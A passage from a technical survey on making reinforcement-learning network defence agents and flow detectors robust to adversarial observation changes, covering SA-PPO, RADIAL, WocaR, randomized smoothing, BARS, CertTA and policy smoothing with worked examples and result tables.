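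Guaranteeing that the defence agent loses no more than 20 would require that no allowed observation move the actor's probabilities by more than 0.001. Trained neural networks are unlikely to be that steady everywhere. The bound is weak because it has to cover computer networks where a mistake is permanent. With γ = 0.99, the agent from the previous example loses about 100 from a 1% chance of a mistake per step. In many real networks, an agent can often restore a machine later, but the bound does not account for this.

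### From the bound to SA-PPO

Since α doesn't depend on the actor, training can tighten the bound only by reducing D. SA-PPO does this by adding a penalty to the ordinary PPO loss:

L = L_PPO + κ · Σ over visited x of [ max over x̃ in B(x) of KL(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x̃)) ]

The weight κ sets the balance between reward and stability. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence replaces D because it is easier to compute for most distributions, and D can never exceed √(KL/2). In the FGSM example, the KL divergence is about 0.025, so D can be at most 0.1115, and its actual value is 0.1112. For robots, whose actions are continuous, the penalty becomes the squared distance between the average actions for x and x̃, scaled by the actor's variance.

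The penalty also replaces the maximum over all states with a sum over visited states. This is a bigger concession, because a low penalty during training no longer guarantees anything about states the agent has never visited. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) accordingly lists such penalties among the empirical defences.

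The penalty also rewards consistent outputs, whether or not they are correct. A flow detector that gives every flow a 50% chance of being malicious has a penalty of zero, and so does one that misses a particular attack under every allowed change. Only the PPO part of the loss trains the detector to label flows correctly.

The agent still acts on clean observations while it collects experience, unlike in adversarial training, and this seems to make learning much more stable. When Zhang and colleagues attacked half of a PPO agent's training steps, its clean score on the Hopper robot was 174, compared with 3,168 for ordinary PPO and over 3,500 for SA-PPO. However, the attacked agent was a poor baseline because it was trained with the weak critic-based attack, and the similar baseline in the ATLA study did not collapse.

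### Finding the worst observation

The penalty contains a maximum over B(x), which the training program has to find or at least estimate for every visited state.

A gradient search can't start from x, because the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero there and the gradient is also zero, so the search would never move. Zhang and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each step, and found ten steps sufficient. Like PGD, this search may miss the worst observation, which makes the penalty too small.

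Convex relaxation computes an upper bound on the true maximum, so lowering this bound also limits the maximum. The simplest version is interval bound propagation, which replaces each feature with a range and works out the resulting range for every later quantity in the network. If each feature's range extends ε either side of its clean value, the range of a weighted sum is centred on the sum's clean value and its half-width is the sum of |wᵢ| · ε. The method then applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, to both ends of the range.

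This example uses an invented detector with two features, one layer of two ReLU units and a budget of ε = 0.10. The detector labels a flow malicious when the score z is above zero.

| Quantity | Clean value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| x₂ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| s₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| s₂ = x₁ + 2x₂ − 1.1 | −0.10 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| h₁ = ReLU(s₁) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
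| h₂ = ReLU(s₂) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| z = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.1 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.90 |

The lowest score in the last row is 0.20 − 2 × 0.20 + 0.1 = −0.10, so the intervals do not rule out a manipulated flow passing as benign. No manipulated flow can do so, however, because the lowest score that any allowed observation produces is 0.30. The intervals give a lower value because they combine the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.50, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 0.70, and no flow can have both.

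A tighter relaxation keeps track of the shared features. Between s₂ = −0.40 and s₂ = 0.20, the ReLU function never rises above the straight line (s₂ + 0.40)/3. Substituting this line for h₂ gives

z ≥ (4/3)x₁ − (7/3)x₂ + 0.067

which is at least 0.033 everywhere in the budget. That is enough to prove that the label stays "malicious", though it is still well below the true minimum of 0.30. In terms of the actor's probabilities, the intervals allow a change of up to 0.17, the line 0.14, and the true figure is 0.07.

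The error tends to grow from layer to layer, and other researchers had reported unstable training with intervals alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined intervals with a linear relaxation, which can take about three times as much computation as running the network normally. This slowed robot training only modestly, because the simulator took up most of the training time.

They tested PPO agents on three robots against five kinds of attack. The table gives the clean score, then the lowest average score under attack.

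| Training | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker, ε = 0.05 | Humanoid, ε = 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 / 733 | 4,620 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| SA-PPO, SGLD | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

SA-PPO improved robustness on all three with little or no loss of clean performance. The version that used gradient steps did better under attack than the version that used convex relaxation, even though only convex relaxation gives an upper bound on the penalty. None of the five attacks used a learned adversary, so the scores may overstate its robustness.

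### RADIAL: an upper bound on the loss

SA-PPO penalises any change in the actor's output, whether or not it does harm. RADIAL, introduced by Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, applies the interval bounds to the training loss itself:

L = κ · L_normal + (1 − κ) · L_worst

In one version, L_worst is an upper bound on the normal loss under attack. To compute it, the program replaces each action's probability with the lowest one possible within the budget if the action's advantage is positive, and the highest if it is negative. The agent therefore learns to keep good actions probable and bad ones improbable under any manipulation within the budget.

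In the interval example, the clean probability of "malicious" is 0.65 and the lowest the intervals allow is 0.475. If the critic has learned the expected reward of 0.29, drawing "malicious" has an advantage of 0.71. The actor's loss is then −0.71 × log 0.65 = 0.31 in ordinary A2C and −0.71 × log 0.475 = 0.53 in RADIAL. Drawing "benign" has a negative advantage, so RADIAL uses the highest probability the intervals allow for it, 0.525. Training on either draw raises the lower limit for "malicious", so for a flow detector, RADIAL is very close to the established practice of training a classifier on interval bounds.

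The other version works only with a finite set of actions. It compares the lowest possible score of the chosen action with the highest possible scores of the others, and penalises any overlap. The penalty grows with the difference between the actions' clean probabilities (or, for DQN, their estimated returns), so swapping two equally good actions adds no penalty. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this version worked better on Atari games, where they tested DQN and A3C, the original asynchronous form of A2C. They used a ten-step PGD attack. The game scores are for clean images, then for budgets of 1/255, 3/255 and 5/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

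| Agent | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1,326 / 30 / 0 / 0 | 43,390 / 0 / 0 / 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 / 1,350 / 1,348 / 1,183 | 44,495 / 44,445 / 39,560 / 23,820 |
| A3C | 1,109 / 1,103 / 535 / 115 | 34,420 / 31,040 / 3,025 / 350 |
| RADIAL-A3C | 1,037 / 975 / 949 / 712 | 34,825 / 31,960 / 29,920 / 31,545 |

The unprotected A3C agent withstood attacks with the smallest budget, while DQN failed completely. A2C likewise did better than DQN on two of Merzouk's three datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that A3C held up better because its training was more random and its network had pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several neighbouring values. The attack was also fairly weak because it was designed only to change the agent's action, not to make it worse. In some tests, a larger budget raised the agent's score. The researchers warn that their method covers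 only changes within a norm, and that terms like "certified defense" can mislead people who don't know the limits.

### WocaR: learning the worst-case value

An agent with a very stable actor can still enter situations where one wrong action is disastrous. WocaR, from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), trains a second critic to recognise such situations.

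Convex relaxation first identifies the set A_adv(x′) of actions that some allowed observation could make the agent choose in the next state x′. The second critic then learns to predict the return if the worst of these actions always follows:

Q_worst(x, a) = r + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(x′) of Q_worst(x′, a′)

It learns from experience the agent already collects, so there is no separate adversary to train. The relaxation may include actions that no attack can trigger, so the exact solution of this equation is a lower bound on the true worst-case value. A trained critic only approximates that solution.

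In an invented example with γ = 0.99, a defence agent must decide whether to isolate a suspicious machine or keep watching it. Watching gives an immediate reward of 0. At the next step, the right action is worth −2 and the wrong one −50, and a false observation could lead the agent to take either. Isolating gives an immediate reward of −5, but afterwards the right action is worth −1 and the wrong one −2.

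| Action | Ordinary critic | Worst-case critic |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.98 | 0 − 0.99 × 50 = −49.5 |
| Isolate | −5 − 0.99 × 1 = −5.99 | −5 − 0.99 × 2 = −6.98 |

The ordinary critic favours watching and the worst-case critic favours isolating. WocaR trains the actor on a weighted combination of the two. It also keeps SA-PPO's stability penalty, but gives it more weight in states where the choice of action matters more:

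w(x) = maxₐ Q(x, a) − minₐ Q(x, a)

Neither idea helps a flow detector much. With γ = 0, the worst-case critic learns the immediate reward, as the ordinary critic does. The weight is 1 − (−1) = 2 for every flow, so WocaR becomes SA-PPO with a different κ. The weights would differ only if the rewards did, for example if a missed attack were penalized more than a false alarm.

On Atari games, WocaR's advantage showed mainly under a stronger attack. On BankHeist with an attack budget of 3/255, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN both scored 1,176 under PGD, and WocaR-DQN scored 1,214. Under PA-AD, the learned attack that had broken ATLA's agents, SA-DQN scored 489, RADIAL-DQN 508 and WocaR-DQN 754. Liang and colleagues also report that WocaR-PPO needed about half the training steps of RADIAL-PPO and the ATLA methods on three of the four robots.

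### How the scores have held up

In 2025, Li and colleagues retrained all three methods with the official code, using 17 agents per method and reporting the median. The table compares their results with those of Liang and colleagues, giving the clean score and then the lowest average score under attack. Both studies' attacks included learned adversaries and PA-AD.

| Method | Hopper, 2022 | Hopper, 2025 | Walker, 2022 | Walker, 2025 | HalfCheetah, 2022 | HalfCheetah, 2025 |
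|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 160 | 3,081 / 79 | 4,472 / 804 | 4,662 / 336 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,048 / −213 |
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 856 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,875 / 997 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,780 / 1,443 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,740 / 1,439 | 3,254 / 993 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 4,739 / 1,327 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,616 / 2,390 | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 4,723 / 2,270 |
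| BARPO | – | 3,684 / 1,340 | – | 4,732 / 2,699 | – | 4,837 / 3,181 |

WocaR's worst-case scores fell by roughly half or more, and the ranking changed. SA-PPO, the oldest of the three methods, beat WocaR on Hopper. It also beat WocaR on the Ant robot, scoring 2,355 to 1,830 under the worst attack, although SA-PPO had scored −1,296 on Ant in the 2022 study. Such large swings suggest that scores depend heavily on luck in training and on how hard the testers searched for attacks. All three methods still beat plain PPO on every robot, so the general approach seems sound even if the exact scores are unreliable.

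BARPO, the last row, is Li and colleagues' new method. They showed that training directly against the strongest adversary lowered clean scores by 32% to 72%. They attribute the drop to the adversary making the path to better policies so uneven that training gets stuck at safe but mediocre ones. BARPO mixes ordinary PPO training with training against a milder adversary, which changes the actor's probabilities as much as possible without trying to minimise the return. It had the best worst-case score on all four robots in their tests. But its scores are no higher than those WocaR's developers reported in 2022, so its lead depends on the 2025 reruns being reliable.

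WocaR has also been hard to transfer to SAC, the algorithm behind the SA3C-ID detector. In *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024), training collapsed as the attack budget grew, even with bounds tighter than interval bounds. The suggested reason is that the actor was never exposed to an adversary during training. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) develops a method for off-policy algorithms like SAC, which learn from stored experience, in the same SA-MDP setting.

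*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) puts the attacker back into training with a value-based method. The agent acts on attacked observations but computes its learning targets from the true states, which a simulator can supply. Some attack research, such as *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has moved beyond the norm ball. One reason the paper gives is that defences using diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, can now cope with norm-bounded attacks even at large budgets.

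### Using these methods on flows and alerts

The theory of the SA-MDP doesn't require B(x) to be a ball. The value bound holds for any set, including the set of feasible changes in a threat model for network traffic. But the search for the worst observation has to change.

The program can apply gradient steps to the modifiable features only, recalculating the other features from their formulas after each step and computing the gradient through those formulas. The limits can differ for increases and decreases. If attackers have no reason to alter benign flows, B(x) can contain only x when x is benign, so the penalty applies only to malicious flows.

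Interval bounds need more care, because they work on boxes. Take the example flow and the attacker's limits from the earlier threat model. The smallest box that contains every feasible result has these ranges:

- Duration: 2 to 12 seconds
- Forward packets: 20 to 70
- Forward bytes: 2,000 to 22,000
- Forward packets per second: 1.7 to 35
- Average forward packet size: 29 to 1,100 bytes

A bound computed on this box is valid, but the box also contains impossible flows, such as one with 20 packets over 12 seconds at 35 packets per second. The detector would have to label those correctly too, which might cause more false alarms. Splitting the box by duration excludes some of these flows. For durations of 8 to 12 seconds, for example, the packet rate ranges only from 1.7 to 8.75 per second. The program can then compute a bound for each part and keep the worst.

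The problem is easier when the attacker cannot change some of the features. In the earlier calculation with 76 features, a budget of 0.05 could move a weighted sum by 1.9, but if only 13 features can change, it could move the sum by only about 0.33. The intervals could therefore be much tighter for realistic attacks on traffic than for an L∞ ball of the same size, provided the attacker's limits are similar in scaled units.

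If a defence agent observes 13 alert bits and an attacker can falsify up to two of them, the attacker has 92 possible observations to choose from, including the true one. The program can try them all, so it may not need a relaxation.

The SA-MDP assumes that an attack leaves the true state unchanged, but most of an intruder's actions against a defence agent change the network itself. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) studied attacks that change the environment and found that existing robust training methods may not be suitable. The SA-MDP's assumption fits a flow detector better, because padding a malicious connection does not change its correct label.

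Drones that must avoid collisions while an attacker interferes with their observations are an application close to security. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) uses the SA-MDP penalty with convex relaxation as a baseline and tests it under PGD and spoofing, in which the attacker feeds the drone false signals. A norm ball suits a drone's position better than it suits network traffic, because position is continuous and an attacker can shift it a little in any direction.

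## Certifying a single decision

A certificate for one decision proves that the detector gives every observation in a stated set B(x) the same label as the observation x. If x comes from a malicious flow that the detector labels correctly, and B(x) contains every manipulated version of x that the threat model allows, no attack in that threat model can get the flow past the detector.

Certified accuracy is the share of test cases that a detector both labels correctly and certifies at a given budget. Computed on malicious flows alone, it gives an upper bound on the FNR under any attack within that budget. If a detector certifies 70% of malicious test flows, its FNR on that test set cannot exceed 30%. The true worst-case FNR may be much lower, because a missing certificate can simply mean that the proof was too weak. Attacks give a lower bound. If PGD gets 12% of the same flows past the detector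 within the budget, the worst-case FNR is between 12% and 30%. As with any FNR, these figures need to be reported with the FPR.

### Bounding the output or taking a vote

The interval and linear methods used in robust training can certify a decision by bounding the network's output over the whole set. The resulting certificate is deterministic and applies to the deployed network itself.

This method works only if every operation in the network has a bounding rule. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, could not apply it to ACID, a traffic classifier with sine-based activation functions, because they knew of no reasonable linear bound for those functions.

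Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by treating the network as a black box and taking a vote over its outputs on noisy copies of the observation. The certificate applies to this voting procedure, not the original network, so the organisation has to deploy the vote, which requires extra computation.

### The smoothing procedure and its radius

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, uses the standard procedure, which goes back to work by Cohen and colleagues in 2019:

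1. Make a few copies of the observation (Li uses 20), add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and note the most frequent label.
2. Make a larger batch of new noisy copies and count the votes for that label. The copies must be new because the first batch is biased towards the label it selected.
3. Compute p, a lower confidence bound on the share of votes the label would win if the number of copies were unlimited.
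4. If p is above 0.5, return the label with the radius below. Otherwise abstain.

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 means that 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28. The smoothed detector keeps its label for every change δ with an L2 length below R.

The reason is geometric. Changing the observation by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The shift costs "malicious" the most votes if the network's decision boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ, with all the "benign" region on the far side. Even then, the share of votes for "malicious" after the shift is at least

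Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

and this stays above one half until ‖δ‖₂ reaches σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can move an observation with 76 free features by up to ε√76 in L2, so this certificate covers an L∞ change of only 0.32/√76, or about 0.037. That is slightly less than the budget of 0.04 at which a universal perturbation got 90% of malicious flows past a DQN detector.

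The number of votes also limits the radius. If all N votes agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/N), which is below 1 for any finite N.

| Votes, all for the same label | Largest possible radius | With σ = 0.25 | L∞ equivalent over 76 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.83σ | 0.46 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 0.071 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 0.092 |

Sampling a finite number of noisy copies reduces the certified radius, as the linear actor from the FGSM example shows. Its boundary is flat, so the formula would be exact with unlimited votes. The malicious flow lies at an L2 distance of 0.149 from the boundary, and 72.4% of its noisy copies would get the label "malicious", which gives a radius of 0.149. With 1,000 copies and 724 votes for "malicious", p falls to about 0.68 and the certified radius to about 0.116.

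A defender also has to decide how to treat abstentions. In the example with p = 0.9, an attack of length 0.30 stays within the certified radius but can cut the share of votes for "malicious" to 53%. With 1,000 votes at 99.9% confidence, the detector abstains unless a label gets at least 550, so it would probably abstain on the manipulated flow. If abstentions are treated as benign, the attack succeeds despite a valid certificate. Abstentions therefore need to raise an alarm, and those on benign traffic count towards the FPR.

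### Smoothing values and probabilities

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, adapted smoothing to agents that estimate a value for each action. Their method computes a separate certificate at every state the agent visits. It averages the estimated return Q(x, a) over noisy copies of x, and the agent takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. The certified radius is

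r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

More noise makes the average value change more slowly as the observation changes, but it can bring the average values of the two best actions closer together, so the best σ depends on the agent and its environment.

Rescaling is difficult for a value-based agent because nobody knows the true range of its outputs. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from a large sample of states and clip any value outside it. Suppose a flow detector's average values are 0.8 for "malicious" and −0.8 for "benign". With a range of −1 to 1, these become 0.9 and 0.1, and with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.32. With a range of −10 to 10, the same values become 0.54 and 0.46, and the radius shrinks to 0.025. If the range is too narrow, the certificate is still valid, but it applies to an agent with clipped values, which may choose different actions from the original agent.

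An actor-critic detector does not need this estimate because the actor's probabilities already lie between 0 and 1. The defender averages π(a | x) over noisy copies and uses the averages as q₁ and q₂. With two labels, q₁ and q₂ add up to 1, so the formula reduces to σΦ⁻¹(q₁).

Averaging probabilities requires a different confidence bound, however, because the average is not a count of votes. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wu and colleagues use for values, also works for probabilities. With 1,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, it subtracts 0.059 from the average. Even if the actor gives "malicious" a probability of 1 on every copy, the radius is at most 1.57σ, compared with 2.46σ for votes. Voting also gives a larger radius when the actor's probabilities are consistent but moderate. If it gives "malicious" a probability of 0.6 on every copy, the vote is unanimous and the radius is still 2.46σ,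 while averaging gives only about 0.1σ.

Both versions certify an agent that always takes the winning action. An actor that samples its action has no single decision to certify, but the formula for the shifted cloud still limits how far an action's averaged probability can fall. If that probability is 0.90 and σ = 0.25, a change of length 0.1 cannot push it below 0.81.

Comparing the winner with the runner-up is useful when a network defence agent has many possible actions. If three actions receive 50%, 30% and 20% of a very large vote, the simple formula gives a radius of zero because the winner has no majority, while the runner-up formula gives 0.26σ.

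Wu and colleagues tested nine training methods meant to make agents robust, in two Atari games, a driving simulator and a pole-balancing task. In the game Pong, the certified radius rose and fell periodically, so the agent was easier to mislead at some moments than at others. Plotting the radius over time for a defence agent could show which network conditions make its decisions fragile. It would not show whether those decisions were good, because the certificate only guarantees that the agent acts as it would have without the attack.

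### Noise for uneven traffic features

Adding the same noise to every feature suits images, where every pixel has the same meaning and range, but not rescaled traffic features. Researchers have designed other kinds of noise for supervised traffic classifiers and anomaly detectors. None of the certified traffic systems below is actor-critic, but the method carries over to an actor-critic flow detector because it needs only the labels the detector outputs.

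BARS gives each feature its own amount of noise. In the simpler version, BARS-L, feature i receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation wᵢ, and the certificate covers every change for which

√( Σᵢ (δᵢ/wᵢ)² ) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)

This region is an ellipsoid. With p = 0.9 and standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.50 for two features, it covers a change of up to 0.064 in the first feature alone or 0.64 in the second alone. A training procedure chooses the weights by reducing the noise when the detector mislabels noisy copies and increasing it when the labels stay correct, so that the copies gather near the decision boundary. A second search then adjusts the overall amount of noise to maximize the average radius.

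On ACID, BARS-L increased the mean radius by 15% to 27% compared with uniform noise, depending on the class of traffic. The radius rose from 0.34 to 0.41 for botnet traffic and from 0.11 to 0.13 for password guessing on FTP servers. These averages over features overstate robustness, because an attacker can use the weakest feature. On ACID, a more elaborate version, BARS-G, had a mean radius of 0.186 for one flooding attack, but the radius for the number of bytes in the connection's initial window was only 0.052.

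The radii reported for BARS-G, which uses non-Gaussian noise, are larger still, but those certificates are doubtful. Its theorem compares the original observation under one noise distribution with the manipulated observation under another, which depends on the manipulation. The manipulation is unknown in deployment, so a detector cannot generate the second kind of noise. Replacing the exact Gaussian function with a rough approximation also increased the mean radius on one dataset from 0.16 to 0.42. Rougher arithmetic should not normally make a proof stronger, although the approximation may have led the search to better noise. BARS-L avoids the problem with the theorem because its noise distribution stays the same when the observation changes.

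Wang and colleagues also used their noise to retrain detectors. This improved clean performance on CADE, a system that detects kinds of traffic absent from its training data. With BARS-L, false positives fell from 3.5% to 2.2%, and it still missed no attacks in that test. On ACID, retraining reduced the success of PGD from 100% to 45% at an L∞ budget of 0.2, which is much larger than the certified radii, but an attack that generates perturbations without seeing the traffic in advance still succeeded 85% of the time.

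### Adding noise only where the attacker can

Li, whose earlier study grouped features by who controls them, added noise only to the features that the attacker directly controls. There are 14, 25 or 27 of these, depending on the dataset. The detectors are language models with eight billion parameters that read a description of each flow. Li trained them on clean flows and two or four noisy copies of each, then certified them using 200 votes and σ = 0.25.

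In the table, smoothed accuracy is the share of unmanipulated flows for which the correct label wins the vote, even if the margin is too small for a certificate. The last column is the share certified at a radius large enough to cover an L∞ change of 0.05 in every controllable feature.

| Dataset and model | Smoothed accuracy | Certified at L2 radius 0.05 | Radius needed for L∞ 0.05 | Certified at that radius |
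|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 82% | 76% | 0.187 | 69% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 79% | 68% | 0.187 | 55% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 88% | 82% | 0.250 | 65% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 100% | 100% | 0.250 | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 83% | 76% | 0.260 | 66% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 70% | 69% | 0.260 | 65% |

On CIC-IDS-2018, the models had a clean accuracy of about 84% before Li added noise, so smoothing lowered accuracy by two to five percentage points. These figures are rough because each row is based on only 120 to 168 flows, with 40 from most classes. Some radii would also grow with more votes. The median radius for LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018 was 0.456, the maximum possible with 200 votes, so at least half of the flows it certified had a unanimous vote.

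Training on noise had the largest effect on certified accuracy. Without it, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 was between 14% and 57% on the first two datasets. On RT-IoT2022, even training with two noisy copies per flow left it at 4% for LLaMA3 and 10% for Qwen3, and four copies raised it to the values in the table. But on CIC-IDS-2018, using four copies lowered LLaMA3's certified accuracy from 76% to 61%.

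Using the same noise in training and certification seems to matter more than which features receive it, which weakens the case for restricting the noise. When Li certified the LLaMA3 model trained on restricted noise with noise on every feature, its certified accuracy on CIC-IDS-2018 fell from 76% to 4%, mainly because it abstained on 68% of flows. A model trained and certified with noise on every feature reached 57% on CIC-IDS-2018 and 99% on HIKARI-2021, compared with 76% and 82% when training and certification both used restricted noise.

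### Linked features and flags

Li's certificate assumes that everything outside the controllable group stays fixed, which isn't true of real traffic. An attacker who adds packets also changes the packet rate, which Li classes as only indirectly controllable, so the resulting observation lies outside the certified set however small the change is. Li correctly points out that links between features within the controllable group don't invalidate the certificate, but the certificate doesn't account for links to features outside the group.

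Smoothing can close this gap because the theorem makes no assumptions about the detector. A defender can add noise to only the modifiable quantities, recalculate every feature that depends on them and then run the network. The recalculation then counts as part of the detector, so the certificate applies to changes in the modifiable quantities. With the five modifiable features in the earlier flow example, a radius of 0.32 would cover an L∞ change of 0.32/√5, or about 0.14, instead of 0.037, if "malicious" still wins the same share of votes.

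The noise can also follow the limits in the example threat model: 10 seconds, 50 forward packets and 20,000 forward bytes. If the noise in each feature is s times the attacker's limit, covering all three changes at once requires

s · Φ⁻¹(p) ≥ √3

Even with 1,000 unanimous votes, s must be at least 0.70. For a flow that lasts 2 seconds and has 20 forward packets carrying 2,000 bytes, that means adding noise with standard deviations of 7 seconds, 35 packets and 14,000 bytes. Few detectors are likely to recognise every noisy copy as the same attack without also flagging much ordinary traffic. Part of this protection is also unnecessary, because Gaussian smoothing protects equally against adding and removing packets, and this attacker cannot remove them.

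*CertTA*, by Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), bases its noise on the changes attackers make to packets. It creates random copies of the traffic using padding, delays and inserted dummy packets, and its certificate covers combinations of these changes. Yan and colleagues tested it with six traffic classifiers on two datasets, against three kinds of attack. They report much stronger guarantees than uniform smoothing or BARS, with very little loss of performance on clean traffic. Of the published designs, CertTA most closely fits the threat model of an attacker who sends real traffic.

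Binary features cause a different problem. Gaussian noise turns a flag of 0 into a value such as 0.3, which real traffic never contains. Rounding the noisy value to 0 or 1 fixes that, but flipping one flag still moves the observation by an L2 distance of 1. With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 votes, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.62, so no certificate covers a flipped flag. Li describes the certificate as conservative for flags because an attacker limited to a radius of 0.15 cannot flip one, but a real attacker who controls a TCP flag can.

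Random flips are a more natural noise for such features, and the certificate is then measured in the number of flags the attacker may change. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive a joint certificate for discrete and continuous changes. They developed it for models that combine several kinds of input, but a flow with flags and timings also mixes discrete and continuous values. For a defence agent that reads only a few alert bits, trying every observation the attacker can produce gives an exact certificate without noise.

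### Does certification make a detector secure?

Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their criticism applies to both output bounds and smoothing.

A certificate shows that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If 90% of the noisy copies of a malicious flow get the label "benign", smoothing with σ = 0.25 certifies the mistake out to a radius of 0.32. Certified accuracy on a test set excludes such mistakes, but calculating it requires true labels, which are unknown for live traffic. The detector also computes its certificate around the observation it receives, which an attacker may already have changed. Cullen and colleagues call this problem detection without distinction. They also stress that a guarantee in one norm may provide little assurance against attacks measured in another, and that users may expect more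 from a "guaranteed" defence than its certificate covers.

Certifying received flows partly answers the objection about live traffic. Suppose the detector certifies a received flow as benign with a radius of at least ε, and the attacker changed it by no more than ε. The original flow then lies inside the certified region, so the detector would have labelled it benign too. If the flow is malicious, the detector would have missed it even without the manipulation, and the clean FNR already includes that mistake. A defender can therefore accept "benign" labels only when their radius is at least ε and send everything else for inspection, although this produces more false alarms.

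This answer depends on the attacker staying within the budget ε. In image research, a small budget is somewhat justified because a person may notice a larger change. Network traffic has no such limit. An attacker can make any change that keeps the attack working and does not attract attention, so the disagreement is about whether anyone can define a budget that includes those changes and is still small enough to certify.

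Wu and colleagues give the main argument for attempting certification. Strong adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken defences supported only by experiments, and a proof would prevent this for the changes it covers. A certificate measured on labelled test traffic has this advantage even if it provides little information about an individual live flow.

Certificates may also help detect changes larger than those they cover. Wang and colleagues altered botnet flows by up to 0.4 per feature to make ACID label them benign, then flagged any "benign" flow whose BARS-L radius was below 0.2. This caught 92% of the altered flows, and 98% of the flagged flows had been altered. But the attack was not designed to produce a large radius. The universal perturbation that Zhang and colleagues published in 2026 is designed to move flows well inside the benign region, which an attacker would need to do to defeat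 this check.

Yan and colleagues instead combine certified classifiers with anomaly detectors. The certificates cover small changes to the traffic, and the detectors should catch large ones because they make it look unusual. They report consistently high success against attacks of different strengths. Neither would cover a change that is too large for the certificate but leaves the traffic looking ordinary. Slowing down a password-guessing attack might be such a change.

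## Certifying the result of a whole episode

A flow detector's decisions don't affect which flows arrive next, so the certificates for its single decisions can be added up to certify a whole episode. This doesn't work for a network defence agent, because one changed action can change every later observation, and the certificates computed along the agent's normal trajectory don't cover those new observations.

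If every decision in every possible episode had a certificate, no attack within the budget could change an action, and the return would stay the same. A single uncertified decision is enough to lose this guarantee. If each decision independently has a 99% chance of being certified, only 37% of 100-step episodes are certified at every step. Certifying each step also treats all decisions as equally important. In the game Pong, the agent's moves matter far more when the ball is approaching its paddle than when it is moving away, so a guarantee about the final score could hold even if an attack changed some moves.

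### Policy smoothing

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, developed a guarantee of this kind. The agent adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation and acts on the noisy version. It takes no vote, unlike a detector that smooths a single decision, so it runs its network only once per step. The attacker has one budget for the whole episode:

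√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + …) ≤ ε

Here δₜ is the change at step t. The attacker may spread the budget evenly or spend it all on one critical step.

To compute the certificate, the defender runs the noisy agent through many episodes without an attack and estimates the probability p of some outcome, such as a return above a threshold. Under any attack within the budget, the outcome still occurs with probability at least

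Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

Suppose the agent's return exceeds the threshold in 90% of noisy episodes, and ε = σ. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, subtracting ε/σ = 1 leaves 0.28, and Φ(0.28) is 0.61. The attacker therefore can't reduce the agent's success rate below 61%. The table gives the guarantee for other values.

| Success rate without an attack | ε = 0.5σ | ε = σ | ε = 2σ | ε = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
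| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 86% | 54% |

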